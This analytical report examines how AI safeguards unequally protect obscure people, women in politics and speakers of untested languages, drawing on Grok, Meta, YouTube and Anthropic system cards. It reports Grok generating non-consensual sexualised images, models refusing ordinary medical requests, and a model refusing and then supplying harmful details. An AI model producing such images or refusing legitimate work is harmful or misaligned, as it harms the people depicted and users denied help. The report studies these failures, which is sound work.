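An image generator can copy a face directly from an uploaded photograph, and one clear picture from a council's website or a Facebook page may be enough. It can then fake an obscure person whose face it never learned in training, while the face-matching filter still fails to recognise that person.

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) provides some direct evidence of this reversal. In one test, a Google image model refused every request to edit photographs of ten public figures but accepted every request involving AI-generated faces, which it could not recognise as anyone.

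Accepting unknown faces can be reasonable, because most people who upload a photograph probably want to edit a picture of themselves, a friend or a relative. A tool that refused every unfamiliar face would be useless to them. A company that wants to protect unknown people without blocking these users has two main options. It can check that the person in the photograph has agreed, or it can look at what the edit would do to them.

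Consent checks vary widely in strength. By March 2026, Sora accepted uploaded photographs of people if the user first declared that those people had consented, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content*. Such a declaration may deter careless users and gives OpenAI grounds to punish those who lie, but it will not stop someone already willing to fake a bribery scandal.

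Meta went further in July 2026 with Muse Image, a new image generator that let users tag any adult's public Instagram account and put that person in a picture. Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) reports that account holders had to opt out if they objected and received no notice when someone used their likeness. Meta said the tool had protections against violent, sexual and defamatory pictures of real people.

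With the feature, users didn't even need to find and upload a photograph. It would have worked for a school caretaker as easily as for a film star, if both had public accounts. But film stars had more help avoiding it. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA told its members to opt out and published instructions, and the talent agency CAA demanded that Meta ask for consent first. A caretaker who didn't follow the news might never have learned that the feature existed.

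Meta withdrew the feature within days and admitted that it had "missed the mark", as Euronext's *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash* reports. Famous people's complaints also helped people who had no agent or union, because Meta changed the rule for everyone instead of just adding the actors who complained to a list of protected people.

### Judging the picture instead of the person

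A safeguard that checks images for harm can work without identifying the person shown. A faked photograph of a man accepting a bribe could damage him whether he is a senator or a councillor, so a filter could block the edit in both cases.

Recent systems have the means to do this. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes several layers of checks. Language models screen the request before it reaches the image generator. A separate model, trained to reason about the user's intentions and OpenAI's rules, then examines the text, any uploaded images and the finished picture. It can block the request at either point.

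OpenAI tested these layers with difficult prompts designed to produce forbidden images. The larger of its two new models had low failure rates for such prompts. It showed the user an unsafe image for 0.35% of the political prompts and 1.64% of the prompts in a mixed category that includes fabricated or compromising pictures of real people.

OpenAI did not publish separate results for famous and unknown people, or for different countries. The rate for local politicians could be higher than the 0.35% average if most of the test prompts were about national leaders. Some pictures are harmful only in context. A picture of a councillor shaking hands with a local gang leader looks innocent if the system can't identify the gang leader. A model is more likely to have information about a senator's associates than about a councillor's.

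### Voice cloning needs only a recording

Voice cloning tools normally copy a recording that the user supplies, so obscurity offers little protection if a usable recording exists. Many local politicians have spoken on the radio or at a filmed council meeting, and private people post videos of themselves.

In 2024, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that campaigns against online abuse, found that at least six popular voice cloning tools could produce convincing election disinformation. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that the tools imitated leading American and European politicians. If a tool fails to protect a national leader, it is unlikely to recognise a councillor's voice. But the results are old for such a fast-changing technology, and they do not show whether tools that have since improved their safeguards did so for everyone.

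Requiring proof of consent would work well for voices. A tool could ask the speaker to read a random sentence aloud and check that the live voice matches the recording. This would protect a councillor as well as a president, without the company having to store a list of voices.

### Whom the tests leave out

People make fakes of minor politicians. In a school board race near Columbus, Ohio, three male candidates published AI-generated clips of their three female opponents saying outrageous things, and the men lost, according to The New York Times' *The age of artificial intelligence political ads is upon us*. Private people are targets too. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) found that they outnumbered celebrities in sexualised fakes on the forum 4chan.

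AI-generated material has also reached ordinary local campaigns. *New campaign tracker reveals 90% of AI election content has no label* (2026), by researchers at the University of Amsterdam, reports 46 AI-generated items in the town of Lelystad during that year's Dutch local elections, nearly all from candidates of a single party. This shows how widely local politicians use the tools, but not how often they fake their opponents or whether a safeguard intervened.

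However, tests of the safeguards mostly use world-famous people. In the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Image Factories*, four image generators produced election disinformation in 41% of 160 attempts in 2024. The only people named in its examples were Biden and Trump.

A larger study from Sony did vary people's popularity and origin. Hoag, Modas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, tested 14 image generators in March 2026 with prompts about fictional characters, company logos and 46 celebrities. The celebrities included "more mainstream" and "less mainstream" names from both Western and East or Southeast Asian countries. All 11 commercial models refused some requests, but at widely varying rates.

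Even the less mainstream celebrities were not obscure. The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B to generate the names, so everyone on the list was famous enough for a small model to name. The categories covered actors, musicians, artists and entrepreneurs, but not politicians. The study can therefore show differences in protection among celebrities, but not whether a councillor is less protected than a celebrity.

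Video tests have a similar limit. When Rubinson and Chomnalez tested Sora for NewsGuard in October 2025, they deliberately left out claims about named officials, because OpenAI's rules already barred videos of public figures. *OpenAI's Sora* (2025) reports that Sora produced convincing videos for 16 of 20 false news claims, including one that showed a Moldovan election official destroying ballots. Sora did block requests that named Volodymyr Zelensky, the president of Ukraine.

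The Moldovan official in the video was not a real person, so neither a rule against copying famous faces nor a rule requiring consent would have applied. The video could still expose real election workers to suspicion, since viewers might believe that it showed someone at their own polling station.

There is especially little evidence from outside the West. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) found that image generators' refusals were skewed by region as well as by topic, but it did not compare named people. None of the image, video and voice tests described here used photographs or recordings of real local politicians in Africa, Asia or Latin America, and none sent the same requests about a national leader, a councillor and a private person. The idea that unknown people are less protected when someone uploads their photograph therefore rests mainly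 on how the safeguards work and on one small test with artificial faces.

### Protection that people must sign up for

Some platforms search for fakes after publication, but only for people who have enrolled. The best-documented scheme, YouTube's likeness detection, scans new videos for enrolled people's faces and shows those people possible fakes, which they can ask YouTube to remove.

YouTube developed the system with CAA, the same talent agency that later criticised Meta, and opened it to different groups over about 20 months. The history in Rijo (2026), in *Likeness detection*, and YouTube's later announcement show who came first:

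| Date | Who could enrol |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | a few star creators, including MrBeast |
| October 2025 | creators in the Partner Program, who earn money from their videos |
| March 2026 | a pilot group of officials, political candidates and journalists |
| April 2026 | celebrities represented by talent agencies and management companies |
| May 2026 | all creators aged 18 or over, in stages |
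| December 2026 | anyone with a YouTube account |

YouTube eventually opened its deepfake detection to anyone with an account, according to Bell's *Anyone with a YouTube account can now enroll in its deepfake detection* (2026). Until then, it had extended access largely in order of fame and income. About 4 million creators were eligible by March 2026, according to MediaPost's *YouTube Brings AI Likeness Detection To Journalists, Civic Leaders*, but only a small pilot group of politicians and journalists could join that month. YouTube did not disclose the group's size or its members' countries. In April, YouTube's *Expanding likeness detection to the entertainment industry* (2026) made celebrities eligible even if they had no YouTube channel. Local politicians outside the pilot had no such exception.

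YouTube had a reasonable argument for starting with prominent people. Leslie Miller, its vice president for government affairs, said the risk of impersonation was "particularly high for those in the civic space", according to Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026). A fake of a national politician can also mislead far more voters than a fake of a councillor, and a gradual launch lets a company fix errors before millions of people depend on the system. These reasons justify a temporary gap, but they do little to justify leaving a councillor without the tool during an election.

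Opening enrolment to everyone removes the formal difference between famous and unknown people, but practical differences remain. YouTube's published rules for creators required people to be over 18, provide a government identity document and record a video of their face. Verification could take up to five days, which is a long time in the last week of an election campaign. YouTube did not offer the feature in some countries. A celebrity's agency can handle much of this, while a councillor has to learn about the scheme and find time to use it.

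The scan checks only new uploads, so enrolling after a fake appears may not find it. Someone who finds the video another way can still file a privacy complaint, but YouTube does not remove every video that people report. It considers factors such as whether the video is parody or satire. Since August 2026, enrolled people have also been able to file a claim that blocks a video completely, although the uploader can dispute it.

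Voices have received less protection than faces. In May 2026, YouTube's likeness detection still covered only faces, according to PPC Land's *YouTube's AI face shield now covers every creator 18 and over*. YouTube added voice matching in September, but as an extra check to make its matches more accurate (Macdonald, 2026, *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections*). In December, Diab (2026) announced in *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music* that YouTube could also detect AI imitations of singing voices. That helps musicians, but an imitation of a councillor is more likely to be a speech or a phone call.

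Wide eligibility does not prove that the scheme protects many people. YouTube has called the number of removals "very small", according to eWeek's *YouTube Expands AI Likeness Detection to Celebrities*. This could mean that harmful fakes are rare on YouTube, that the system misses them, or that enrolled people seldom ask for removal. Separate figures for celebrities, local politicians and private people would help distinguish these explanations.

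Enrolment schemes differ in whether they protect unknown people by default. Sora's cameos were meant to protect everyone who had not enrolled, while YouTube's scan looks only for people who have. The councillor in Kano would need to enrol before anyone uploaded the fake, and even then the scan would not find a picture that spread only through WhatsApp groups.

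## Are women in politics less protected?

Sexual fakes of politicians overwhelmingly depict women. For *Deepfake Pornography Targeting Members of Congress*, the American Sunlight Project, a Washington non-profit, searched 11 deepfake sites for members of the US Congress. It found 26 members, 25 of them women. The sites depicted nearly one in six of the women in Congress, compared with one in 386 of the men.

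The project reported that women were 70 times as likely as men to appear, but its own fractions give a ratio of about 64. It found only one man, and finding a second would have halved either ratio. Women were still clearly more likely to appear, since they held fewer than a third of the seats and all but one of the people it found were women.

According to The Markup's *1 in 6 congresswomen targeted by AI-generated sexually explicit deepfakes* (2024), the researchers built a search engine that looked for the first and last names, abbreviations and nicknames of members of Congress. The search returned 35,239 mentions. This total presumably could include the same video more than once if it appeared on several sites, and it would leave out fakes posted without a name. Younger members were more likely to appear in the results, but party and home state made no difference.

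In *Who Gets Deepfaked*, Shultz extended the search to about 2,200 members of parliament in eight democracies and to two dozen sites, and found dozens of their names. In these preliminary results, gender was by far the strongest predictor of whose names appeared, while age, seniority and migration background predicted little. Shultz has not yet published figures for the gap between women and men, and plans to present the full study at the end of 2026.

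Legislators were also less likely to appear if their country had an explicit law against sexual deepfakes. Shultz sees this as a sign that such laws deter people. But eight countries are very few for comparing laws, and the countries differ in other ways that could matter, such as how well the sites' users know their politicians.

Stephan (2025), in *A Weapon Against Women in Politics*, collected 100 reported cases of fakes from 14 countries, and only three involved men. The women ranged from presidential candidates to city commissioners. Stephan searched English-language reports, so the collection probably misses many cases elsewhere and cannot show how common the fakes are in any country.

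### Why exposure does not measure safeguards

These studies count fakes but do not show whether any safeguard failed, because many of the fakes come from tools that never had one. "Nudify" apps are built to turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, which a mainstream chatbot's safeguards should block. Other fakes are made with open models, which anyone can run without the original developer's filters. At least 21 of Stephan's 100 cases involved older methods such as Photoshop.

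Stephan cites a study in which 19 of 20 nudify apps specialised in undressing women, and Shultz notes that many such apps do not work on pictures of men. Even if ChatGPT refused every request to undress someone, these apps would still produce the same images.

The problem is also older than today's image generators. Stephan cites a 2016 survey of 55 women parliamentarians from 39 countries, in which 42% said that "extremely humiliating or sexually charged" images of them had circulated on social media.

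Even when every fake comes from a chatbot with safeguards, exposure depends on how many fakes people request. Suppose users ask a chatbot for 1,000 sexual fakes of female legislators and 20 of male ones, and its safeguard fails 10% of the time for both. The chatbot would produce 100 fakes of women and two of men, so women's exposure would be 50 times as high without any gap in the safeguard's coverage.

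### An Indian and an American image on Meta's platforms

Two cases from 2024 involved a safeguard that applies after images are published. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, examined two AI-generated nudes, one resembling an Indian woman and the other an American woman. The Board's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) calls both women public figures without naming them or saying whether either is a politician, but the same rules protect politicians.

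| | Indian woman | American woman |
|---|---|---|
| Place of the post | an Instagram account for AI images of Indian women | a Facebook group for AI creations |
| Detection | a user reported it as pornography | software matched it to a copy that Meta had already removed |
| Review | the report and an appeal both closed automatically | experts had reviewed the earlier copy |
| Removal | after the Board took the case | automatic |
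| Entry in Meta's matching bank | after the Board asked why it was missing | before this post |

The matching bank stores digital fingerprints of forbidden images so that software can find and remove further copies. Meta's staff generally have to approve each addition. Meta told the Board that it had added the American image because media reports showed that it was spreading, and that there were no such reports about the Indian one. Press coverage therefore affected who got automatic protection, much as fame can affect whose name is on a generator's blocklist.

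The American image was more explicit, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of nationality. It showed someone groping the woman, which broke both Meta's nudity rule and its rule against sexualised photo manipulation. The Indian image showed a nude woman from behind and broke only the manipulation rule, because it didn't meet Meta's definition of a "close-up".

That difference could have affected the review. Meta's system could close a report if nobody reviewed it within 48 hours and its software did not rate a violation as highly likely. The only exception was child sexual abuse material. An image that the software classified as mild was therefore more likely to go unreviewed, whatever the woman's nationality. But this does not explain why Meta left the Indian image out of the matching bank even after deciding it broke the rules.

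### The politicians Grok undressed

In December 2025, users of the social network X increasingly asked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to put women in bikinis. They typically asked in replies to other people's posts, and Grok published the resulting images on X. According to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), plain requests were enough to get these images.

In *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) analysed 20,000 of the images from the last week of December and the first day of January. About 53% showed people in minimal clothing, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. An AI model classified the images, but a manual check of 100 images gave similar proportions.

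Estimates of the total vary with the definition. The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that 1.8 million posts, or 41%, contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images of men, women and children over 11 days, but did not establish how many of these people had consented (The Star, *Musk's Grok created three million sexualised images, research says*, 2026).

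The Center's examples included Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister, and Kamala Harris. No full count of the politicians affected is available. Bouchaud identified more than 350 public figures in Grok's images, about a third of them political, but does not say how many of those images were sexualised. Donald Trump was among the people Grok depicted most often.

Jess Asato, a British Labour MP, gave the most detailed account by a politician. Users began requesting sexualised images of her around 11 January 2026, days after she criticised such images of other women. She compared the images to a stranger undressing her in public, according to WTOP's *UK lawmaker says she is suing Elon Musk’s company over fake Grok* (2026).

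Asato sued xAI in June. She alleges that one video, based on a television interview, contained abusive details that no user had requested, according to JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk’s xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026). Her lawyers also allege that Grok's system prompt included an instruction to "assume good intent" and placed no restrictions on adult sexual content. xAI had not filed a defence when JURIST reported on the case in July.

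If the allegation about the system prompt is correct, Grok's missing restriction exposed everyone, not just women or politicians. Women suffered most because users mainly targeted them.

### Did the restrictions differ by country?

On 9 January, X limited Grok's image generation to paying subscribers. About five days later, it announced two further measures. The first stopped Grok's account from editing photographs to put real people in revealing clothing, and it applied to all users. The second blocked the generation of such images only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", according to a statement quoted by DW. X did not name the jurisdictions.

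Such a block presumably depends on the user's location, not the victim's. It could stop someone in a country with a strict law from making a fake of a local politician, but someone abroad could still make one.

The worldwide measure also had gaps. When the Associated Press checked Grok the next day, an "Edit image" button on X still worked for free users, as did Grok's own website and app. A free account in California could still produce pictures of people in bikinis (Kurtenbach, 2026, *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*).

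The measures reduced the number of images on X. AI Forensics found that the share of Grok's images showing people in minimal clothing fell from about half to under 10% by 13–14 January. Some of that fall came before X announced the measures, so X had probably already begun to change its safeguards.

Reuters then tested Grok with photographs of its own reporters, six men and three women in the United States and Britain. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 attempts in mid-January and 29 of 43 in late January. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama declined identical or nearly identical requests, which shows that a mainstream chatbot could block them whether the photograph showed a man or a woman.

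Reuters did not publish separate results for the two countries, so we can't tell from its test whether the location-based block protected people in Britain better than people in America. And creating a non-consensual intimate image did not become an offence in Britain until February, after both rounds of testing.

Government and court actions also made protection differ between countries. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok in January. Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks after X announced its changes, according to LexisNexis' *Elon Musk’s Grok still produces sexualised images at times*. In March, an Amsterdam court issued a ban covering the Netherlands. Blocking the whole service protects local people from local users, but it also takes the chatbot away from harmless users.

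### More attempts against women

The simplest explanation for women's greater exposure is that more people try to make fakes of them, and there is strong evidence for this. CIR's *Grok'd*, a rapid analysis of 1,625 requests for abusive images, found that 72% concerned women, and 98% of those were sexualised.

If people try to make fakes of women more often than of men, more fakes of women will result even if a safeguard works equally well for both sexes. We can't tell from the Grok data whether its safeguards did, because the two available samples came from different days and measured different things. Women made up 72% of the targets in CIR's sample of requests, which covered every kind of abuse, including images that were not sexual. They made up 81% of the people in minimal clothing in Bouchaud's sample of images. The higher share might mean that requests about women succeeded more often,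 but it might also reflect the differences between the samples.

Bouchaud's figures also imply that about 60% of the pictures of women and about 40% of the pictures of men showed minimal clothing. Because the figures leave out requests that Grok refused, this difference could reflect either what users wanted or what the safeguard let through.

### Degrading images that are not nude

A nudity filter can miss an image that humiliates someone. Women in politics are especially vulnerable to such images where voters judge them by their modesty. The Oversight Board's 2024 decision cites a deepfake of a Bangladeshi politician in a bikini, which could do serious damage in Bangladesh but might not break any rules elsewhere.

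Changing a woman's clothing in a picture can be abusive even when the result shows little skin. WIRED's *Grok Is Being Used to Mock and Strip Women in Hijabs* reviewed 500 of Grok's images from early January. In about 5%, users had made Grok remove a woman's religious or cultural clothing or dress her in it. A filter may classify a picture of a Muslim politician without her headscarf as an ordinary portrait. X's ban on "revealing clothing" went beyond nudity but would not obviously cover that picture.

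Better detection would not solve the problem if the rule is too narrow. The Oversight Board's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*, a 2026 decision, concerns an Instagram video that a user in Latin America reported as an AI-generated impersonation of a friend. It showed a woman adjusting a tight dress, with her underwear visible in a few frames. Meta's software flagged the post the next day, and two users reported it, but nobody reviewed it at first. Meta's experts eventually found no violation and only hid the video from people under 18.

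Meta said it would have removed the video if the woman had reported it herself, because her report would have shown that she did not consent. But she had already closed her account. The Board ordered Meta to remove the video and recommended letting people choose friends or relatives to report such content for them.

Experts told the Board that many platforms use Western-centric definitions of sexual harm. In some conservative communities, a fake image of a fully clothed woman in public with men can lead to forced marriage or violence. A rule based on nudity may protect women less than men even if it applies equally to both, because the images it permits are more dangerous to women.

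This explanation fits the individual cases well, but nobody in these sources has measured how often nudity filters miss degrading pictures of politicians. A broader filter that treated every picture of a woman with a man as suspicious would block many ordinary campaign photographs, so moderators would need to know the local context and whether the picture was fake.

### Women who are little known abroad

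Meta's reliance on press reports is the best evidence that enforcement is slower for less famous people. The Board warned that such reports do not help private people, because journalists seldom cover their cases. A woman who is prominent in her own country can have the same problem if Meta's staff do not notice the local press.

Where a woman lives can also determine how she reports an image. At the time of the 2026 decision, Meta's special form for reporting intimate images, which listed deepfakes as a category, was available only in Texas and Florida, though Meta planned to extend it to the rest of the United States. People outside those two states had to use the general reporting system, in which both the Indian image and the Latin American video had gone unreviewed.

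Resources matter even within one country. After the American Sunlight Project told members of Congress about the fakes, the sites removed all or nearly all of the material about many of them. But Stephan reports that Sabrina Javellana, a city commissioner in Florida, could not afford a lawyer to pursue everyone who had made fakes of her and decided not to seek re-election, although she was confident of winning.

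Similarly, victims had complained about Grok earlier, but the problem attracted wide attention only after it involved children, the Princess of Wales and large numbers of women, according to the University of Oxford's *Chatbot-driven sexual abuse* (2026).

However, fame does not guarantee quick removal. Stephan notes that sexual fakes of Taylor Swift received 27 million views in 19 hours on a platform that prohibited them. In June 2026, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported that sexual fakes of famous women were still available. Famous women attract more fakes and more help, so the number of fakes still online does not show how fast a company removes them.

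A fair comparison would measure how long a platform took to remove equally explicit images of women with different levels of fame abroad. The Oversight Board's cases do not allow this comparison because the images differed and the decisions do not give comparable removal times.

### Does a safeguard treat women and men differently?

None of the studies described here compares equally prominent women and men from the same country. The Congress study comes closest because it compares women and men in the same national legislature, but it measures exposure rather than protection. In the Princeton study of image generators during the 2024 election, Harris was the only woman among eight politicians, so any apparent effect of gender in her results could also be due to her candidacy or fame.

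Informal tests of Grok have had conflicting results on whether women are less protected than men. The technology site Gizmodo found that Grok made explicit videos of famous women, including Melania Trump, but only shirtless ones of men, according to The Present Age's *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient*. In a later test, in January 2026, National Public Radio found that Grok's public account had stopped producing images of scantily clad women but sometimes still produced images of men in bikinis, as Michigan Public (2026) reports. A male reporter at The Verge also found that Grok readily undressed him, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*.

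xAI may therefore have repaired the safeguard for women first, which would make sense because they were the main targets. For a short time, a man might have been less protected than a woman against the same request. But the same request is not always equally harmful. A shirtless picture of a male minister may be merely embarrassing, while a topless picture of a female minister could end her career, so a fair test would have to match the likely harm as well as the wording.

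Reuters made similar requests to four chatbots, using both male and female subjects, which is part of what a better comparison would need. However, it reported only combined totals, and its subjects were journalists rather than politicians.

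## How do gaps arise in companies' testing and enforcement?

Before releasing a model, a developer chooses which languages, countries and kinds of people to include in its safety tests. The tests don't measure how well the model protects anyone left out, and averaging the results can hide weaker protection for some of those included. The developer then decides which known faults to fix, and after release its reviewers handle only some of the reports they receive.

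Anthropic is a useful example because it publishes a long report, called a system card, with each major model. The table compares the tests of harmful requests in the *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 and the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1.

| Model and test | Date | Policy areas | Languages | Results for each language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
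| Opus 4.1, abridged test | August 2025 | "a wide range" | English | English only |
| Opus 4.6, standard test | February 2026 | 15 | seven | yes |
| Opus 4.6, harder test | February 2026 | 14 | English | English only |
| Fable 5.1, standard test | September 2026 | 16 | the same seven | no |

The tests cover only seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. Anthropic's usage policy, which the tests are meant to check, isn't limited to those languages and forbids the same things in Hausa as in English.

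### Testing an update only in English

Opus 4.1 was a small update to Opus 4, so Anthropic ran a shorter test to look for meaningful changes. Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76% of the harmful requests, slightly more than the 97.27% for Opus 4.

It is reasonable to test a smaller update less, but testing only in English assumes that an update with little effect in English also has little effect in other languages. That assumption can be wrong. For example, the extra safety training that Neuwinger and colleagues gave the small open model Olmo sharply raised over-refusal in Swahili but left it unchanged in English. That training probably changed Olmo far more than the update changed Claude, so Opus 4.1 may have had no such problem, but an English test could not have detected one.

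### Why these seven languages?

Anthropic added Hindi to the standard test for Opus 4.6 and explained that it is the most widely spoken Indic language. It gave no reasons for choosing the other six languages in the test. The number of speakers can't be the only criterion, because the test omits Spanish, Portuguese and Bengali. The seven languages use six scripts, so Anthropic may have wanted variety in writing systems.

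A list of test languages can include many scripts and still leave out the languages where safeguards are most likely to fail. In the small open models that Aziz, Hanif and Koto tested, refusals dropped most steeply between a middle group of languages, including Hindi and Korean, and a bottom group, including Swahili, Khmer and Yoruba. Anthropic's list contains none of the bottom group, so it stops roughly where that drop began. Large commercial models have often had smaller gaps, so Claude may have no such drop, but results from these seven languages can't show whether it does.

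Anthropic publishes results on Claude's abilities in more languages than it uses in these safety tests. Its guide for developers gives scores on a general-knowledge exam professionally translated into 14 languages besides English, including Yoruba. The difference is partly practical, because software can mark a multiple-choice exam in any language, whereas judging whether a paragraph of Yoruba is harmful takes a grader who reads Yoruba well. Still, the exam scores show that Claude can be useful in Yoruba, and none of the three system cards shows whether it refuses harmful requests in that language.

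A model's behavior can also differ by language in ways other than refusals. *One Model, Many Personalities* (2026) describes research that Anthropic published that July on the values Claude expresses in different languages. It reports that Claude tended to question the user's assumptions in English and Russian, defer to the user in Arabic, and carry out requests in Indonesian without mentioning its own uncertainty. If that pattern extends to health questions, an Indonesian speaker with a mistaken belief about a medicine would be less likely to get a warning than an English speaker. A test that counts only harmful answers to forbidden requests would miss this difference.

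Tests can also cover a narrow range of countries. To check whether Claude treats political views fairly, Anthropic uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, each pair making the same request from opposite political perspectives. In its example, a request about healthcare policy is written once from a Democratic point of view and once from a Republican one. Such pairs suit a country with two dominant parties, but they are harder to write for Kenya or the Netherlands, where many parties compete and alliances change.

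### Harder tests, but only in English

By early 2026, recent Claude models scored close to 100% on the standard test, so the results no longer distinguished them well. Anthropic therefore generated 140,000 prompts, all in English, with 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless ones for each of 14 policy areas. It made the intent of the harmful prompts less obvious and added long justifications or an academic setting to the harmless ones.

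The results for harmless requests show how much an easy test can miss:

| Model | Refused in the standard test, English | Refused in the harder test, English |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.37% | 0.04% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.22% | 0.83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.04% | 8.50% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.04% | 6.01% |

Sonnet 4.5 refused one in 2,500 harmless requests in the standard test and about one in 12 in the harder test. In one example, a medical student asked about the common symptoms of chemical exposure and explained at length why they needed to know. Sonnet 4.5 treated the long explanation as a sign of deception and refused, while Opus 4.6 answered.

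Anthropic published only the standard result for Hindi and Korean, in which Sonnet 4.5 refused about 0.1% of harmless requests in each language. A Hindi-speaking medical student who wrote an equally long explanation might have been refused far more often than that.

### What an average can hide

Anthropic published Opus 4.6's harmless response rate overall and for each language. The table converts these rates into unsafe response rates to make the differences easier to see.

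| | English | Arabic | Mandarin | French | Korean | Russian | Hindi | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, unsafe | 1.40% | 1.81% | 2.66% | 1.54% | 2.91% | 1.96% | 2.08% | 2.05% |
| Opus 4.6, unsafe | 0.89% | 0.13% | 0.36% | 0.28% | 0.28% | 0.39% | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| Opus 4.6, harmless requests refused | 0.37% | 1.09% | 0.56% | 0.54% | 0.82% | 0.35% | 1.06% | 0.68% |

Sonnet 4.5 gave unsafe answers twice as often in Korean as in English. The difference of 1.5 percentage points is unlikely to be chance. Anthropic gives a margin of error of 0.11 points for all seven languages together, and the margin for a single language should be about √7 times as large, or 0.3 points. But a grader that was stricter in Korean could have produced the difference.

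Opus 4.6 had the opposite pattern, giving unsafe answers most often in English. Arabic speakers were the least likely to get an unsafe answer but three times as likely as English speakers to have a harmless request refused. Anthropic suggests that the model balances caution slightly differently in some languages. All these rates were low, and the overall figures represented both models fairly.

The overall figures for Fable 5.1 are less reassuring because they come without a breakdown. The model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests when Anthropic tested it without a system prompt, and to 99.53% with the system prompt from claude.ai, its consumer chatbot. If each language had the same number of prompts, the overall rate is a simple average. One language could then account for all the failures, which sets an upper limit:

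highest possible unsafe rate in one language = number of languages × overall unsafe rate

With the claude.ai prompt, the average failure rate across the seven languages is 0.47%, so the rate in any one language can be at most 7 × 0.47%, or 3.3%, which rules out a large gap. Without a system prompt, the average is 5.33%, so the rate in one language could be as high as 7 × 5.33%, or 37%. A model that failed 3% of the time in six languages and 19% in the seventh would have about the same average.

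Nothing in the published results suggests that Fable 5.1 has a gap between languages, and earlier models had only small ones. The overall unsafe rate for Opus 4.6 was just 0.36%, which was low enough to rule out a rate above 2.5% in any language. A breakdown by language would have been much more informative for Fable 5.1. The test prompts also changed between the two system cards, so the rates do not show that Claude became 15 times less safe.

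An average over topics can hide a weakness in one of them. *Section 8*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives an overall harmless response rate of 97.84%, although the model failed more than 25% of the time on illegal and controlled substances. If the test had 16 policy areas of equal size, a 25% failure rate in one of them would raise the overall failure rate by only 1.6 points.

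Sixteen areas in seven languages make 112 combinations. If these count equally and all the failures fall in one of them, even the 99.53% for claude.ai is consistent with a failure rate of about 53% for that area and language (112 × 0.47%).

Languages that a company doesn't test do not affect its model's average unsafe rate. Suppose a model has an overall unsafe rate of 0.47% across seven tested languages and a rate of 40% in Hausa, which is not tested. Adding Hausa to the test would raise the overall rate to 5.4%, although no user would be less safe. A company that reports only the overall rate therefore makes its model look worse by testing more widely. There is no evidence that this has influenced Anthropic's choice of languages, and publishing a separate rate for each language would remove the problem.

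### Who looks for faults

Standard tests find the faults their designers thought of. Red-teaming can find others, but only in languages the testers use. Anthropic hires people through data-work platforms to compare answers, evaluate safety and try to make its models misbehave. In the Fable 5.1 card, the company describes standards for these workers' pay and well-being but does not name their languages or countries.

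Specialist firms also tested Fable 5.1, mainly to see whether it would help with cyberattacks. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on it and sent more than 6,500 requests, and 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts. Anthropic does not report which languages they used. It also does not report the languages used in its tests of longer conversations, in which policy experts describe a user's aims and tactics and another Claude model plays that user.

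Few attempts in a language can make it look safe. If a fault appears in one of every 200 requests, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is:

chance = 1 − (1 − 0.005)^n

Suppose a guardrail fails on 1 in 200 requests in both English and Hausa. A testing team that sends 1,000 requests in English has a 99% chance of seeing at least one failure, but only a 22% chance if it sends 50 requests in Hausa.

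The joint government test that Vij and colleagues reported shows what testers can find when they speak more languages. It covered ten languages, six of which are not on Anthropic's list: Cantonese, Farsi, Japanese, Malay, Swahili and Telugu. Answers mixed languages in every language tested except English and French, and those in Malay and Cantonese drifted into similar languages. Gibberish was more common in Farsi, Telugu and Swahili. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, refusals tended to be indirect, which the testers linked to politeness.

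In the joint test, a more serious fault appeared in Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Swahili, where the models sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions. Anthropic found something similar in Fable 5.1, which sometimes refused the explicit request but then gave related practical details. For example, it declined to name an injection dose and then described how to make the injection safer. Anthropic did not report whether this happened more often in some languages. Of the five languages above, its standard test could have detected this behavior only in Mandarin.

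The joint test's findings show which kinds of fault an English-speaking team would be unlikely to notice. The test used models other than Claude, so the findings are not evidence that Claude has the same faults in Malay or Telugu.

### Deciding which faults to fix

Fable 5.1 scored nearly two percentage points lower on safety than Opus 5, the previous release, when tested without a system prompt. Most of the difference came from requests about illegal substances. Anthropic said it graded strictly on purpose and that many of the answers it marked as harmful had discouraged drug use. It released the model and relied on the claude.ai system prompt to reduce the problem.

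Anthropic had already used this remedy with Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It says updates to the claude.ai system prompt "largely dealt with" faults in how those models handled self-harm and child safety. Changing a prompt is much faster than retraining a model, and for Fable 5.1 it increased over-refusal only slightly, from 0% without a system prompt to 0.34% on claude.ai.

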